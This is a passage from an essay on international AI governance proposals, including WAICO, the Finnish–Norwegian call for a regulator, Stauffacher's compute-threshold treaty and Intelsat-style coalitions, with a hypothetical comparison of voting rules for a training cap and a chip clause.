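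China has founded a smaller organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). President Xi called it an answer to the Global South. Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

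After the signing, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It plans to offer practical partnerships and training for developing countries, so members take on few burdens and outsiders lose little beyond a share of its programmes. China proposed the organisation and hosts it, so it could still have much influence over it without any formal privilege.

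The Finnish–Norwegian call of September 2026 is only a statement, but it is the closest a large group of governments has come to asking for a safety regulator. Its signatories, who include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, doesn't specify how those states would then decide. The signatories also ask that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kazakhstan's president signed two months after his country joined WAICO, so smaller states evidently don't have to choose one camp.

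Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries, not including the United States or China, had backed the call within four days. In November, governments and leading AI companies made a related pledge in Paris to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Neither text is binding or penalises those who don't join.

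Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, would make binding rules acceptable by keeping them few. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes three layers. A treaty would cover only extreme dangers that cross borders, such as loss of control over advanced systems or their use for biological attacks. Voluntary technical standards would cover matters such as model testing and incident reporting. Everything else would remain a national decision. He takes the idea from banking, where governments agreed on shared standards after 2008 only for banks whose failure could bring down the global system.

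The binding layer would cover models that show evidence of unusual ability and whose training compute exceeds a threshold set between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The hydropower state's 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach the lower figure and eight years to reach the higher one, so the rule would affect few small states. The UN's Scientific Panel would review the threshold regularly. In return, developing countries would get regional computing centres, help with adapting open models and money to take part in negotiations. Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject a treaty without such a bargain, and he notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. He proposes no voting rule and no penalties for outsiders. His design restricts what an AI power could impose mainly by keeping the treaty's scope narrow, which works only while the threshold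 stays high.

In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, suggested a different model: Intelsat, the American-led consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites from 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision, but it needed partners with another 12.5 per cent of the votes to pass important ones. A 1973 agreement capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent. In a version for AI, a coalition would develop the most advanced systems together, and the United States might accept partners because it would keep the largest say. Investors would make decisions that bound all members, and countries outside the coalition would depend on whatever access it chose to sell. For Barbados, this would be only slightly better than depending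 on one company or one government.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of these proposals. A council of two powers would make the decisions, the rules would bind all parties, and states outside the treaty would lose their chip supply and could face sanctions. No small state could block the council, and nothing in the voting rule would prevent the two powers from imposing their decisions on everyone else.

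### One cap, five rules

A hypothetical world of fifteen states makes the rules easier to compare. The larger AI power has 75 per cent of the computing power and the smaller one has 15 per cent. Three data-centre hosts have 3 per cent each, and ten other states share the remaining 1 per cent. Both AI powers, two hosts and seven of the other states support a cap on training. The third host, which is a spoiler, and the last three states vote no, so the cap would fail under a universal veto.

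Suppose that the AI powers and all three hosts also want a clause to keep advanced chips out of the ten other states, which all oppose it. The table shows the outcome for both proposals. For the Montreal rule, the AI powers and hosts form one group and the ten others form the second. For the GEF rule, computing power replaces money. For the Seabed rule, the AI powers, the hosts and the others each form a chamber. Under these three rules, all fifteen states have already joined a treaty that lets members vote on new limits.

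| Rule | Does the cap pass? | Whom does it bind? | Who can block it? | Does the chip clause pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty among willing states | Yes, among 11 | Those 11 | Nobody | Yes, among 5 |
| Montreal double majority | Yes, 11 to 4 | All 15 | Any 3 of the AI powers and hosts, any 5 of the others, or any 6 states | No |
| GEF double majority | Yes | All 15 | The larger AI power, or any 7 states | No |
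| Seabed chambers | Yes | All 15 | Both AI powers, any 2 hosts, or any 6 states | No |
| Council of two | Yes | States that join, under pressure from chip controls | Either AI power | Yes |

The Montreal, GEF and Seabed rules block the chip clause and allow the cap. Premise 4 is wrong in this example, because the ten weak states get the protection they need and the spoiler can't use it to block the cap.

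Buying votes to impose a rule would cost somewhat less under the Montreal rule's double majority than under a universal veto, but buying votes to block one would cost more. To pass the chip clause, an AI power would have to buy the votes of six of the ten weak states under the Montreal rule, and all ten under a universal veto. At $16 million a year each, the average rise in American aid to a developing country on the Security Council, six votes would cost $96 million a year and ten would cost $160 million. A company that wanted to stop the cap would need only one vote under a universal veto, for $16 million. Under the Montreal rule, three of the ten states already side with the company, and it would have to buy two more votes, for $32 million.

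If the larger AI power turned against the cap, the cap would still pass under the Montreal and Seabed rules, with exactly the ten votes it needs. But the power could then leave the treaty, and the cap would cover only a quarter of the world's computing. The GEF rule would block the cap at the outset and make it obvious that a deal was needed.

The group majorities also leave a lone state exposed. Suppose a treaty closes one host's data centre and harms no other state. The host loses by fourteen votes to one, and a veto would have protected it, so premise 4 has some force here. But an honest host would cast the same vote as one that plans to sell forbidden training runs, so no voting rule can protect only the honest one. A tribunal doesn't need to distinguish them, because it can award either one about $310 million for 10,000 chips. That would cover most of the honest host's loss and give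 the other no right to train.
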